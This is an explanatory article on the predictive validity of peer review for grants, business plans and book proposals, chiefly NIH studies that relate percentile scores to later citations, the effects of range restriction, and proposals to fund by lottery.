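# How well reviewers predict project outcomes from written proposals

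## What it means to forecast a project from its description

Funders, investors and publishers try to predict which projects will turn out well from proposals, which are written descriptions of work that has not yet been done. Much of the research on how well they do this concerns scientific grants, because funding agencies keep numerical scores and researchers can count publications and citations as the outcome (what the project later produced, by some stated measure). Other studies cover new businesses, books and films. The question has recently become relevant to AI as well, since people now review research plans written by AI systems and approve an AI agent's plan of action before the agent carries it out.

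Review panels often have money for only about one in ten applications. In the 2025 call for the European Union's Marie Skłodowska-Curie postdoctoral fellowships, evaluators assessed 16,836 proposals and 1,610 won funding, a success rate of 9.6%, according to the European Commission's *MSCA awards €404.3 million to postdoctoral researchers* (2026). From a proposal, a panel can judge whether the question is still open, whether the method could answer it, and whether the timetable is believable, but it cannot know whether the experiment will work, whether a rival will publish first, or what the field will care about in five years. A good reader could therefore predict some of the eventual differences between projects from their proposals. The studies try to measure how much of the difference is predictable and how much of that real panels detect.

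### What the judges have in front of them

At the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's largest funder of biomedical research, at least three members of a panel read each application and give it a preliminary score from 1 to 9, where 1 is best. The panel normally discusses only the better-scoring half. Every member then scores the applications discussed, and NIH averages the scores for each one. It converts many of these averages into percentile scores, which rank an application among those the panel reviewed. Lower percentiles are better. Staff weigh the result against budgets and priorities before they propose awards, according to NIH's *Request for Information (RFI) on Proposed Changes to Reporting Outcomes* (2026). Many NIH institutes used to set a payline, the worst percentile score they would normally fund, but in November 2025 the agency told them to stop relying on it.

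NIH reviewers see the research plan along with the investigators' names, record and institution. In its training slides for reviewers, NIH (2025) summarizes the criteria as whether the project should be done, whether it can be done well, and whether the people and resources to do it are in place. Since January 2025, reviewers may answer the last of these only with "appropriate" or a note of what is missing, and they may not praise the investigators. NIH's *Progress on Implementation of the Simplified Review Framework* (2025) gives the risk of reputational bias as one reason for the rule. Reviewers gave older scores without this restriction, and studies that follow NIH grants for years afterwards have had to use those older scores.

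A business plan competition usually runs in rounds. Entrants first submit a summary or a full plan covering the product, market, team and expected finances, and judges (often investors, executives or founders) choose finalists from these documents. The finalists then pitch in person, respond to questions and objections, and may show a prototype or some early sales. First-round and final-round scores are therefore forecasts based on quite different evidence, even when a study reports both as the judges' score.

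An acquiring editor at a publishing house buys much of its nonfiction from proposals. A proposal includes an overview, a chapter outline, a comparison with competing titles, the author's credentials and audience, and a sample chapter or two. If the editor likes it, colleagues in sales and marketing help estimate how many copies the book would sell, and the house bases its offer on that estimate. The sample chapter, like preliminary results in a grant application, is a small part of the project itself rather than a description of it. Sales of the author's earlier books, if any, are direct evidence about outcomes. With a first novel, the editor normally reads the whole manuscript, so little remains to forecast except how well it will sell.

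When reviewers also see the applicant's record, it is harder to tell what they learned from the project description. *External Tests of Peer Review Validity Via Impact Measures* (2018), an American Institute of Biological Sciences review of 48 studies, notes that earlier citations are among the strongest predictors of later ones. A panel that sees the applicant's publication list could therefore forecast citations fairly well without learning anything from the description. Studies in which judges saw only text measure something different from studies in which they also knew the applicant.

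### Rejecting, ranking and sizing

Review covers three tasks that need different skills: rejecting flawed proposals, ranking the sound ones, and predicting how large the result will be.

A reader can reject a flawed proposal just by finding its fault, such as a trial too small to detect the effect it is looking for. Reviewers agree more about which proposals should not be funded than about which should, according to work from 1981 cited in *External Tests*. Even so, many projects that get funded fail. *External Tests* includes a new analysis of 227 biomedical awards of about $1 million each, a third of which ended without a single publication. Reviewers had scored these projects only slightly worse than the others, with a median of 1.9 against 1.7 on a scale from 1 (best) to 5 (worst). A single publication is a low standard for success, but some of these projects may have failed for reasons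 that no reader could have found in the application.

When money is short, rejecting weak proposals also leaves too many good ones to fund. The European Commission's *MSCA Seal of Excellence awarded to 9,847 outstanding postdoctoral researchers* (2026) reports that 9,847 proposals in the Marie Skłodowska-Curie call scored 85% or higher but were not funded, about six for every one that was. Choosing among such proposals requires ranking them, and people disagree about whether the scores are accurate enough for that. In August 2026 NIH proposed to stop releasing final scores and percentiles and to tell applicants and staff only whether an application was "most competitive" (the top quarter), "competitive" (the next quarter) or "not discussed". One reason it gave was that scores have "imperfect discriminative ability". The Society for Neuroscience (2026) objected. It granted that scores may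 not separate two neighbours in the ranking, but argued that they can still show a consequential difference between the top and bottom of a group, and that without them review would only screen for eligibility.

Predicting the size of the result is even harder. A panel could rank ten projects correctly without knowing whether the best would beat the next by a little or a hundredfold. NIH asks for a similar prediction when its reviewers score the likelihood that a project will exert "a sustained, powerful influence" on its field. Their rating of the project's importance caps the overall score, however good the methods are. That score then has to combine the chance of getting any result with the chance of getting a big one. These often conflict, because a bold project is more likely than a cautious one to produce something big but less likely to produce anything at all.

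### The measures

Predictive validity is how closely reviewers' scores track later outcomes. Researchers usually express it as a correlation, written r, which runs from −1 to 1. A correlation of 0 means the score doesn't improve a straight-line forecast of the outcome, and 1 means it makes that forecast exact. If r = 0.3, proposals that score one standard deviation (the typical distance from the mean) above the mean have outcomes that average 0.3 standard deviations above the mean. For comparison, *Decision System Engineering* (2026), a paper on bias and noise in decisions, quotes predictive validities of 0.51 for structured job interviews and 0.38 for unstructured ones.

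The square of r, called the variance explained, is the share of the spread in outcomes that the scores account for. Squaring makes a weak correlation look weaker, so an r of 0.3 explains only 9% of the variance. Review can still be useful to a funder when the scores leave the other 91% unexplained.

When the outcome is yes or no, such as whether a firm survived, researchers often report the AUC ("area under the curve"), which is the chance that a randomly chosen successful project had a better score than a randomly chosen unsuccessful one. Suppose two out of ten projects succeed. There are then 16 ways to pair a success with a failure, and if the success had the better score in 12 of those pairs, the AUC is 0.75. Random scores would give 0.5 on average, and scores that ranked every success above every failure would give 1.

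Reliability is how closely different reviewers' scores for the same proposal agree. Studies often report it as an intraclass correlation (ICC), from 0 to 1. *Decision System Engineering* quotes a study in which new reviewers reassessed 150 proposals to the US National Science Foundation. The researchers concluded that getting a grant depended "to a significant extent on chance". The same paper points out that two panels with the same prejudice will agree with each other, so high agreement would not have shown that the scores were accurate. Low reliability does limit predictive validity, though, because the random part of a score cannot predict the outcome.

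All of these numbers depend on which projects a study could follow. Most rejected proposals leave no outcome to measure, so many studies correlate scores with results among funded projects only. This causes range restriction, in which a correlation weakens because only a narrow band of scores is available. If scores and outcomes follow the usual bell-shaped pattern, an r of 0.3 across all applications shrinks to about 0.13 within the top-scoring tenth, even though the reviewers judged every application with the same skill. Following rejected applicants avoids this problem, but the grant itself may then explain why funded projects had different outcomes. One French study in the review *External Tests* found that clinical projects with a grant were much more likely to start than those without, but that among projects that started, the grant made no difference to completion or publication. Results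 also depend on how a study measures outcomes. Of the 48 studies in the review, 33 relied on publication or citation counts, and only 12 used more than one measure.

### What a weak forecast is worth

Suppose the panel with ten applications simply funds the one with the top score. Write each score and each outcome as a number of standard deviations above or below its average. A project's outcome is then r times its score, plus a remainder that the score does not predict and that averages out to zero. So the expected outcome of the chosen project is r times the top score, and if scores follow a normal (bell-shaped) curve:

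expected gain = r × (expected maximum of n standard normal draws)

The gain is relative to picking one of the n proposals at random. For n = 10, the expected maximum is 1.54, according to *Expected Value of Order Statistics for Random Sample from Standard Normal Distribution* in the manual for the statistics package EnvStats. The table shows the calculation for several values of r. Its third column also assumes that outcomes follow a normal distribution.

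| Correlation (r) | Variance explained | Chance that the higher-scored of two random proposals turns out better | Expected gain from funding the top-scored of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1% | 53% | 0.15 standard deviations |
| 0.3 | 9% | 60% | 0.46 standard deviations |
| 0.7 | 49% | 75% | 1.08 standard deviations |
| 1.0 | 100% | 100% | 1.54 standard deviations |

The gain is proportional to r, not r², so a panel whose scores explain 9% of the variance in outcomes (r = 0.3) still achieves 30% of the gain a perfect forecaster would. The gain also grows with the number of applications, but slowly. The expected maximum is 0.56 standard deviations above the mean for two proposals and 2.51 for a hundred.

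The same arithmetic supports the Society for Neuroscience's distinction between applications with neighbouring scores and those at the extremes. Among ten applications, the best score is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, the second best 1.00 above, and the worst 1.54 below. With r = 0.3, the top-ranked project should outperform the last by 0.92 standard deviations but the second by only 0.16, a gap usually smaller than the differences luck makes between individual projects.

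Whether the gain justifies the review depends on how much projects differ and what the review costs. If one standard deviation of outcome is worth $1 million to the funder and each application costs $5,000 to review, then even at r = 0.1 the panel spends $50,000 on ten applications to gain about $154,000. If a standard deviation is worth only $100,000, the same review gains about $15,000, which is less than it costs. A fair account would also include the weeks applicants take to write their proposals, which rarely appear in the funder's budget.

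Real outcomes are often far more skewed than a bell curve, with a few projects getting most of the citations or sales. The formula still holds if average outcomes rise in a straight line with scores. A few huge successes widen the spread of outcomes, which makes even a weak correlation valuable, but they also make r hard to estimate, because it depends heavily on how those few projects happened to score. For data this skewed, Clancy, in *What does peer review know?*, prefers to analyse the logarithm of citations. This makes the estimate more stable, but the resulting correlation no longer converts directly into citations or dollars.

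### Four answers

Researchers and funders hold four main positions on how good the forecasts are. The first is that review predicts outcomes, but only weakly. Clancy concludes this, mainly from NIH grants whose review scores correlated with later citations. The second is that reviewers can weed out poor proposals but cannot rank the good ones, a pattern that *External Tests* reports from several of its studies. The third is that models trained on the results of past projects forecast better than human reviewers. The fourth is that the description doesn't contain enough information to predict the outcome, whoever reads it, so the only way to find out is to try the project.

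## The case that grant panels pick out better projects

Much of the evidence that review scores are related to how projects turn out comes from research by the economist Danielle Li, who said in an interview for the American Economic Association's *How can we make sure the best medical science gets funded?* (2017) that some researchers suspect there is no relationship. People who defend grant panels argue that reviewers are working scientists who know which methods tend to fail and which questions matter. Luck hides most of the effect of this knowledge in any single grant, but the effect should be visible across thousands of them. On this view, the scores only have to pick projects better than a lottery or a ranking of applicants by CV would.

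### Scores and results among funded grants

Li and Leila Agha reported the largest test in *Big names or big ideas* (2015), which Science in the Classroom reprints with explanatory notes as *Does peer review choose the best science?* They followed 137,215 R01s, NIH's main grant for a single research project, funded from 1980 to 2008. The grants averaged about $1.2 million each. For each one, they counted the publications that acknowledged it within five years, the citations to those publications up to 2013, and the patents that acknowledged the grant or cited its publications.

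Li and Agha left out rejected applications to avoid mistaking the effect of having a grant for good judgement by the panel. Grant size does not explain why better-scored projects did better, since the link between scores and outcomes stayed the same when they controlled for it.

This design could understate how informative the scores were if NIH staff funded badly scored applications only when they saw some other sign of promise, because the badly scored grants in the sample would then be unusually good. In practice, NIH almost always funded applications in order of score. Li and Agha also reran the analysis on grants with percentile scores of 15 or better, a range in which NIH funded almost 93% of applications, and the link between scores and citations became stronger.

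Because a panel could forecast citations from the applicant's record alone, Li and Agha estimated what they call value added, which is how much the score tells about a project's results beyond what the applicant's CV already tells. The idea comes from research on schools, where economists credit teachers with their pupils' results only after allowing for how the pupils did before. The model is a Poisson regression, a standard method for counts such as citations:

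expected outcome = exp(β × percentile score + controls)

Each extra percentile point multiplies the expected outcome by exp(β). With all the controls included, β for citations is −0.0158, so a score one standard deviation (10.17 points) worse multiplies expected citations by exp(−0.0158 × 10.17) = 0.85, a fall of about 15%. Li and Agha added the controls in steps, and the table gives, for each step, the change associated with a score one standard deviation worse.

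| What the model holds constant | Publications | Citations |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −14.6% | −18.6% |
| Panel, year and NIH institute | −8.8% | −19.6% |
| Also the applicant's publication record | −7.4% | −15.2% |
| Also degrees and career length | −7.5% | −15.4% |
| Also earlier NIH grants | −7.4% | −15.2% |
| Also institution, gender and ethnicity | −7.3% | −14.8% |

From the second row on, the model compares only grants that the same panel reviewed in the same year, so differences between fields and older grants' extra time to collect citations cannot produce the result. The publication record covers the applicant's papers from the previous five years and the citations those papers had received by the time of review. Adding it weakens the link between scores and citations by about a quarter, and the later controls hardly change that link. Li and Agha take this stability as a sign that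 prestige is not the main reason the scores predict citations. But when they described the publication record in much finer detail, the 15% fell to about 12%, so the standard controls had probably missed part of what a CV shows.

Each one-point worsening in percentile score went with 1.4% fewer citations for applicants with no earlier NIH grant and 1.5% fewer for those who had held one. New applicants have less of a reputation for reviewers to go by, so if reviewers were mainly rewarding fame, the drop should have been much smaller for them.

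Li and Agha found that panel scores were most informative about the most highly cited papers, contrary to the common criticism that panels prefer safe projects and miss the ones that could change a field. With all the controls, a score one standard deviation worse was associated with 16% fewer papers among the 5% most cited of their year, 19% fewer among the top 1% and 22% fewer among the top 0.1%. It was also associated with 14% fewer patents.

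Most of this predictive power was at the very top of the ranking. Grants with percentile scores near 0 produced about 0.05 more top-0.1% papers each than grants near the 10th percentile, which is as many as the average grant produces in total. The difference between the 20th and 30th percentiles was only 0.0004. The percentile scale explains some of this contrast, because ten points at the top usually cover a wider range of raw scores than ten points further down, but it could not explain a hundredfold difference.

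The scores did not predict how many rarely cited papers a grant would produce. This pattern runs counter to the view that panels can weed out poor proposals but cannot rank good ones. However, a sample of funded grants is a poor test of weeding out, because the panels had already rejected the proposals they thought weakest.

Li and Agha report percentages instead of a correlation, but one can be calculated from their figures. In their simplest linear model, a score one percentile point better goes with 5.3 more citations. The standard deviation is 10.17 points for scores and 574 for citations, so the correlation is 5.3 × 10.17 / 574, or about 0.09, and scores explain less than 1% of the variance in citations. Because citations vary so much between grants, even this weak correlation means that a score one standard deviation better goes with about 54 more citations, compared with a median of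 116 per grant.

Range restriction makes the correlation weaker than it would be across all applications. If the same straight line and scatter held for every application, with percentile scores running from 0 to 100, the correlation would be about 0.26. That estimate is probably too high, because the scores predicted much less beyond the 20th percentile.

### Applications that the stimulus rescued

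Li and Agha thought it unlikely that NIH systematically rejects the most promising work because, among the grants it funded, those with better scores tended to produce more high-impact papers. But they had no data on rejected applications. Such data became available after February 2009, when the US Congress responded to the 2008 financial crisis with a stimulus law that gave NIH $10.4 billion to spend within two years. The agency used about $1.7 billion of it on applications that panels had rated well but that had missed the funding cutoff in 2008 or 2009. Park, Lee and Kim (2014), in *Project Selection in NIH*, compared 2,790 of these projects with 9,866 that NIH had funded normally under the same calls for proposals.

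The normally funded projects did better. Among projects that published anything, 7% of the normally funded ones produced a paper in the top 5% by citations, compared with 4% of the stimulus projects. The gap was 2.2 percentage points when Park and colleagues compared projects within the same call. They also ran a comparison limited to projects that began between May and September 2009, so that both groups had similar time to publish. In that comparison, the normally funded projects had about 8% more publications each and 13% more per dollar. Nearly all of this advantage came from R01 grants. The two groups had similar results for the smaller grants that NIH uses for pilot and exploratory work.

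This comparison partly answers the objection that nobody sees what rejected proposals would have produced. Both groups had NIH money, so the panels' choices are a more likely reason for the gap.

The stimulus projects were the best of the rejected ones, so their results reveal little about the many applications that panels rated lower. Because Park and colleagues also had no review scores, they had to compare everything above the payline, including the panels' favourites, with a group from below it. Panels could have produced the same result by recognizing a few outstanding proposals and choosing among the rest at random, and the result doesn't show that the last project funded was better than the first one rejected.

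The stimulus grants also tended to be shorter. The law was meant to get money into the economy quickly, so about 97% of the stimulus projects were due to end within two years, compared with 35% of the others. A two-year project has less time to produce a major paper, and counting publications per dollar doesn't fully correct for that.

It is also unclear whether the panels in this case predicted results any better than the applicants' CVs would have. The gap almost disappeared when Park and colleagues controlled for team size, grant length, the applicants' earlier funding and similar details, and they suggest that NIH may have little insight beyond such visible facts. But they measured team size by counting the authors on a project's publications. A project that publishes more will usually list more authors, so holding that number constant would hide part of any real difference in results.

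Researchers at Rutgers University and the University of Connecticut later applied the same method to NIH's grants for small businesses. According to Gowder, the 479 firms that NIH had chosen first did about as well as the 19 that the stimulus added, or only slightly better. Because one group had just 19 firms, the study could have detected only a large difference between the groups.

### Reviewers who know the applicant's field

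Li (2017), in *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation*, found that it matters which scientists sit on a grant panel, which it would not if scores were only noise. She counted a reviewer as close to an applicant if the reviewer had cited the applicant's work in the previous five years. Close reviewers probably know more about the proposal, but they may also want money to go to their own specialty.

To separate favouritism from knowledge, Li used the difference between NIH panels' permanent members, who serve four-year terms, and their temporary members, who have less influence. She compared applicants at the same meeting who had been cited by the same number of reviewers but by different numbers of permanent members. Favouritism should help all applicants cited by more permanent members, whatever the quality of their work, while knowledge should help the strong ones and hurt the weak ones.

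Li (2013), in a draft of *Expertise vs. Bias in Evaluation*, found both expertise and bias among grant reviewers. Each additional permanent panel member close to an applicant raised the applicant's chance of funding by an estimated 3.1%, as much as a moderate improvement in the application would. But when the panel had at least one such member, the link between an application's quality and its success was more than 50% stronger. The benefit of reviewers' knowledge slightly outweighed the harm from favouritism. According to the American Economic Association, Li estimates that excluding close reviewers would lower the average quality of funded projects by about 3%.

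Li's data also included rejected applications. To compare them with funded ones, she counted citations to papers on the same topic that the applicant published within a year of the review, too soon for the grant to have had much effect. Funded applications averaged 10.3 citations and unfunded ones 8.7. The difference was much larger among the most-cited 1% of each group, where the cutoff was about 308 citations for funded applications and 163 for unfunded ones. This agrees with Li and Agha's finding that panels are best at recognizing the strongest work.

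The method works only because NIH applicants often submit research that is nearly finished. Li notes that the agency expects such extensive preliminary results that applicants commonly publish the proposed work even without the grant. The panels in her study were therefore partly recognizing good results that already existed, which is easier than forecasting results from a plan.

### How much comes from the proposal

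The scores in all these studies also reflect what reviewers thought of the investigator and the institution. Li and Agha could control for publications, degrees and past grants, but not for what colleagues know about each other, such as whose experiments other laboratories can repeat or who has promising unpublished data. A reviewer who has cited an applicant probably knows more of these things, so Li's result may reflect how well reviewers knew the applicant as much as how well they read the proposal.

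The controls can also remove too much. If strong scientists write better plans, some of what reviewers learn from the plan overlaps with the CV, and the model counts it as an effect of the CV. The 15% difference in citations could therefore be higher or lower than the text's actual contribution. Li and Agha found that scores predicted citations less well for new projects than for renewals (a 1.3% difference in citations per percentile point, against 1.8%), as one would expect if reviewers rely partly on work they have already seen. None of these studies tests how well a panel would do with the text alone.

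Clancy reads the same evidence as a case for review and concludes that review "knows a bit". He estimates that a panel can at best pick a project with perhaps twice the average chance of a hit. He bases this on Li and Agha's comparison of top-scoring grants with those near the 10th percentile, and says he might have expected about ten times the chance if review were very accurate. In Li and Agha's data, grants produce on average about one top-0.1% paper per 20 grants. Doubling that rate gives one per ten, so at least nine in ten top-scoring grants would still produce none.

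Clancy's estimate uses the average for funded grants, so he allows that panels may do more good by keeping money away from really bad ideas. Citations are also a noisy measure of a project's worth, which makes any forecast of them look less accurate than it is. Clancy doesn't think this fully explains the weak relationship between scores and citations, because other research finds stronger relationships using the same measure. Even his modest estimate is disputed. Fang and colleagues reanalysed Li and Agha's data and argue that the scores predict nothing outside the top few percent.

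## The case that grant panels cannot rank good proposals

Most critics of grant review accept that panels can reject bad applications but doubt that they can rank the good ones. The best-known evidence comes from *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity* (Fang, Bowen and Casadevall, 2016), which reanalysed the NIH records that Li and Agha had used. The reanalysis included only the 102,740 grants with percentile scores of 20 or better, because paylines seldom went beyond the 20th percentile and at some institutes were close to the 10th. Li and Agha's sample also included grants with scores worse than 40, which would not have been competitive by 2016.

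### Scores within the top fifth

Within this range, scores explained 0.78% of the variance in citations. Fang and colleagues also tried a random forest, a machine-learning method that can detect curved relationships, and it explained about 1%. They then split the grants at the median number of citations, and each grant in the upper half had at least 128. The average percentile score was 9.2 in that half and 9.9 in the other. The AUC was 0.54, only slightly better than the 0.5 expected by chance.

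Fang and colleagues calculate that if NIH could have funded only half of these grants and had followed the scores, a grant from the more cited half would have had a 58% chance of funding, compared with 50% in a random draw. The 58% looks slightly high, since an AUC of 0.54 would normally imply about 53%. The gap probably arises because NIH's scores in these records are whole numbers, so no cutoff splits the grants exactly in half.

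Of the 1,987 grants with a perfect percentile score of zero, 334 (17%) produced no citations. A perfect score therefore does not guarantee citations, but this is evidence of poor ranking only if grants at the 10th or 20th percentile went uncited at about the same rate.

Grants with percentile scores of 2 or better received significantly more citations than the rest, so Fang and colleagues accept that panels can recognize a few outstanding applications. They found no significant difference between grants at adjacent percentile points from 3 to 20, and concluded that most applications in this range were indistinguishable.

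That comparison was unlikely to find a difference even if one existed. Each percentile point had about 4,900 grants on average, and citations had a standard deviation of about 600, so the difference between two neighbouring averages has a standard error of about 12 citations. The overall trend is a decline of only 9.6 citations per point. A steady decline of that size would usually be undetectable between neighbouring points, but it would add up to about 160 citations between the 3rd percentile and the 20th. The actual decline over that range is probably smaller, because the relationship is steepest at the very top, but comparing neighbouring points cannot show that it is zero.

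### Results from single institutes

Earlier studies of individual NIH institutes had mostly found no relationship. Fang and colleagues cite two, Berg's study of renewals at the National Institute of General Medical Sciences and a 2014 study by Danthi and colleagues at the National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. *Association of percentile ranking with citation impact and productivity* (Doyle, Quinn and colleagues, 2015) also found no relationship for new grants that the National Institute of Mental Health made between 2000 and 2009. A larger analysis, *Predicting Productivity Returns on Investment* (2015), covered new cardiovascular grants from 1980 to 2011 and counted articles in the most-cited tenth for their topic and year.

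| Study | Grants | Link between percentile scores and results |
|---|---|---|
| Berg | Over 400 | None |
| Danthi and colleagues | 1,492 | None |
| Doyle and colleagues | 1,755 | None |
| *Predicting Productivity Returns on Investment* | 6,873 | Modest, with an AUC of 0.52 |
| Fang and colleagues | 102,740 | r² = 0.0078, with an AUC of 0.54 |

The five results are not independent, because the largest dataset covers every institute and so includes many of the grants in the smaller ones. Sample size explains some of the difference between them. If the true correlation were about 0.09, as in Fang and colleagues' data, a study of 400 grants would miss it more often than not, but a study of 1,500 would detect it more than 90% of the time. The results from Danthi and Doyle therefore suggest that the correlation was weaker than average at the institutes they studied.

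Doyle and colleagues may have found that panel scores added nothing detectable to predictions of citations partly because they studied only new projects, for which Li and Agha had found scores less predictive than for renewals. Doyle and colleagues also controlled for the grant's size and length and for several facts about the investigator, which would remove any part of the score that reflected those facts. In the same data, the investigator's earlier funding and publications predicted citations moderately well, so a reader with the CV could forecast a grant's citations fairly well without the panel's score.

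Among the cardiovascular grants, those with better scores produced somewhat more top-tenth articles, but they also had larger budgets, and the link disappeared when the analysts counted articles per million dollars. They concluded that the conflict between studies "largely reflect[s] differing questions and outcomes". A funder with a fixed budget has good reason to care about results per dollar. But most studies find that doubling a grant less than doubles its output, so a large grant can look poor on this measure even when its project was the better one. Li and Agha controlled for grant size instead of dividing by it, and still found a link between scores and output.

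The same cardiovascular grants did well as a group, even though the panels were poor at ranking them against one another. They produced 62,468 articles, of which 22% were in the top tenth, more than twice the normal rate. That may reflect the panels' screening, but it may equally reflect the investigators' ability or the funding itself.

*The Validation of Peer Review through Research Impact Measures* (Gallo, Carpenter and colleagues, 2014) reported an R² of 0.44 between review scores and citations for 227 biomedical projects chosen from 2,063 applications outside NIH. This appears to contradict the other studies, but it is not comparable with the 0.0078 for individual grants because it describes how well scores predict the average citations of a group. Gallo and colleagues averaged the citations of all projects with the same score and fitted a line to the 21 averages, which removed most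 of the variation between individual projects. When they compared projects with strong and weak scores, the difference was statistically significant, but their test statistic implies that it accounted for only about 3% of the variance.

### Why the same records support both camps

Fang and colleagues disagree with Li and Agha less than their titles suggest. Li and Agha's figures imply a correlation of about 0.09 between scores and citations across all funded grants. The correlation in Fang and colleagues' narrower sample is also about 0.09 (the square root of 0.0078). Li and Agha reported how much the average outcome changes with the score, and a correlation of 0.09 is enough to move that average noticeably. The same correlation is close to useless for sorting one grant from another, which is what Fang and colleagues reported on.

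Fang and colleagues suggested that Li and Agha's result might not apply to current funding because the study included so many poorly scored grants. The science blog Nintil calls this implausible, since Li and Agha's charts also show the relationship among well-scored grants. Fang and colleagues' own numbers support that objection, because citations fell by 9.6 per percentile point in their top-20 sample, compared with 5.3 across all funded grants.

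They also warned that timing might partly explain the link. Citations per paper roughly doubled between 1980 and 2004, while paylines became stricter, so later grants tended to have both better scores and more citations. This could inflate the correlation in their own analysis, but it cannot explain much of Li and Agha's result, which hardly changed when they compared only grants from the same panel and year.

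#### The missing applications

Both teams could study only applications that NIH had funded, so range restriction weakened their correlations. A standard formula gives the size of the effect:

r′ = r × u / √(1 − r² + r²u²)

Here r is the correlation across all applications, r′ is the correlation within the selected group, and u is the standard deviation of scores in the selected group divided by the standard deviation across all applications. If scores are normally distributed, u is about 0.47 for the top fifth. A correlation of 0.19 across all applications then becomes 0.19 × 0.47 / √(1 − 0.036 + 0.008), or about 0.09, within the top fifth, the value Fang and colleagues found.

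Range restriction could thus have halved the correlation, so panels may predict outcomes better than their critics' figures imply. But even corrected for the missing applications, the correlation of 0.19 is modest. It would explain less than 4% of the variance, and funding the top-scored of ten applications would improve the outcome by an average of 0.29 standard deviations over a random pick, compared with 1.54 for a perfect forecaster.

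The correction also depends on assumptions that fit NIH only roughly. It assumes that outcomes rise in a straight line with scores and scatter equally widely around that line, and that the funder selected on scores alone. The relationship is steeper among the best scores, which would make 0.19 an overestimate. But Gallo and colleagues found that citations also scattered more widely among better-scored projects, which would make it an underestimate. The choice of scale matters even more. If citations rose in a straight line with percentile rank instead of with a normally distributed score, the same data would imply a correlation of about 0.42 across all applications. That is implausibly high, because the relationship flattens beyond the 20th percentile, but it shows how little can be inferred from the funded grants alone.

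Lindner and Nakamura (2015), in *Examining the Predictive Validity of NIH Peer Review Scores*, argue that studies of funded grants are not valid tests of review. Both worked at the NIH centre that runs most of the agency's panels, so they had a stake in the question, but they also had records of applications that NIH rejected. Of 39,337 new R01 applications from 2007 and 2008, NIH funded 17.4%, and 97% of the funded ones had scores at the 30th percentile or better. As a warning, they describe a test that the psychologist Thorndike developed to select trainee pilots. Its scores correlated at 0.64 with success in training, but at only 0.18 among the best-scoring 13%. The formula above would have predicted about 0.34, so studying only top scorers can weaken a correlation more than the formula suggests.

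Lindner and Nakamura found that about 15% of funded applications would not have been funded if NIH had strictly followed the scores. The share ranged from 3% at the National Institute on Aging to more than 30% at some of the smallest institutes. NIH funded only about one in 32 applications between the 35th and 40th percentiles, and staff presumably chose those because they saw something the panel had missed or undervalued. Staff also negotiated changes before making an award. They could drop a flawed experiment or ask for missing information, but the panel's score stayed the same. Both practices would make badly scored grants turn out better than their scores suggest, which would weaken the correlation between scores and outcomes.

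Fang and colleagues argue that the same exceptions might cause the correlation to be overstated. NIH often makes these awards late in the year and with reduced budgets, which could harm the projects' results. In Lindner and Nakamura's data, cuts to budgets and project lengths did grow as scores worsened. It is unclear which effect is larger. The best evidence that neither one created the correlation is Li and Agha's check on grants with scores of 15 or better. NIH funded nearly every proposal in that range, and the correlation was stronger there.

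#### A few grants with most of the citations

In Li and Agha's sample, the median grant had 116 citations and the mean was 291, because a few grants had thousands. In Gallo and colleagues' programme, 30% of the projects received 89% of the citations. Any score that fails to predict the most cited projects will have a tiny r².

Clancy suspects that this explains why Fang and colleagues reached a different conclusion. They analysed raw citation counts, whereas Li and Agha modelled percentage changes. Li and Agha replied to the reanalysis in a comment on the article. Clancy prefers Li and Agha's approach but thinks both analyses show that review is "not super informative".

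A rough calculation supports him on both points. If the logarithm of citations is normally distributed, Li and Agha's mean and median imply a standard deviation of about 1.36. In their model without controls, a score one standard deviation worse is associated with 18.6% fewer citations, or a fall of 0.21 in the logarithm. The correlation on the logarithmic scale is then 0.21 / 1.36, or about 0.15, compared with 0.09 for raw citations. Changing the scale would more than double the variance explained, but only from under 1% to a little over 2%. The calculation leaves out grants with no citations, because zero has no logarithm.

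The AUC has a different weakness, which is that it treats all grants above the median alike. Fang and colleagues used it to measure how well scores separated those grants from the ones below, so a grant with 130 citations counts as the same success as one with 10,000. According to Li and Agha, scores were most informative about the most highly cited papers. This AUC therefore doesn't measure how well panels rank the top grants, which is where they seem to do best. A funder that wants a steady supply of respectable papers could reasonably use it, but it would be of little use to one that hopes for a few major discoveries.

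Gallo and colleagues removed a single outlier before fitting their line because they thought it would create a false trend. The project had a very good score of 1.3 and far more citations than any other. Nintil objects that high-impact science consists largely of such cases. A sample of 227 is too small to show whether the panel recognized an exceptional project or was lucky.

#### Citations as the yardstick

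Lindner and Nakamura also object that citations do not measure scientific value. They say that scientists often cite a paper because it helps their argument, and that papers with novel and striking results attract many more citations than equally relevant papers that reported small effects or none. Journals also prefer striking results, which encourages researchers to run many small studies and publish the ones that worked. Some papers with more than 1,000 citations have turned out to be wrong. A panel that favoured careful, repeatable work might therefore do its job well even if its scores correlated weakly with citations.

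The objection that citations are not a valid outcome weakens the case for panels as much as the case against them. If it is right, Li and Agha's positive result doesn't show that review works either, and Lindner and Nakamura themselves write that review's predictive validity "has not yet been demonstrated empirically". The objection also can't fully explain the weak results, because investigators' earlier records did predict citations in Doyle and colleagues' data. Those records may have an unfair advantage, though, since the fame that brought a scientist citations in the past will keep bringing them. Outcomes such as successful replications or effects on patients' health would make the dispute easier to settle, but they are much harder to collect for a hundred thousand grants.

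### Drawing lots among sound proposals

If reviewers cannot rank good proposals, a funder could choose among them by lottery. Fang and Casadevall (2016), in *Research Funding*, propose that NIH panels decide only which applications are sound, and that a computer then draw the winners from that group. If NIH can fund 10% of applications, they suggest a pool of the best 20% to 30%. A sound application that missed out would enter the next draw four months later without rewriting, and each researcher could enter one application per draw. New investigators might have a separate draw with better odds.

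The quality categories NIH proposed in August 2026 would produce a pool of similar size, since the "most competitive" group is the top quarter. But NIH staff would choose within that group, which Fang and colleagues had mentioned as an alternative to a random draw.

Fang and Casadevall defend the idea partly by analogy with investment. Few professional fund managers consistently beat the stock market, so many investors buy a cheap fund that tracks the whole market. The analogy is imperfect, since picking shares is difficult largely because their prices already reflect what other investors know. Grant applications have no market price, so a panel's knowledge could still help it choose among them.

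The arithmetic used earlier gives an estimate of how much a funder would lose by choosing at random among high-scoring applications. If scores follow a normal curve, the top tenth of applications average 1.75 standard deviations above the mean and the top fifth average 1.40. A random draw from the top fifth would then keep 80% of the gain from funding strictly by score, whatever the correlation, and a draw from the top 30% would keep 66%. With a correlation of 0.19, drawing from the top fifth would lower the average project's outcome by 0.07 standard deviations, or about 40 citations per grant in a group whose median is 128. If outcomes rose in a straight line with scores, most of the benefit of review would come from screening out weaker applications.

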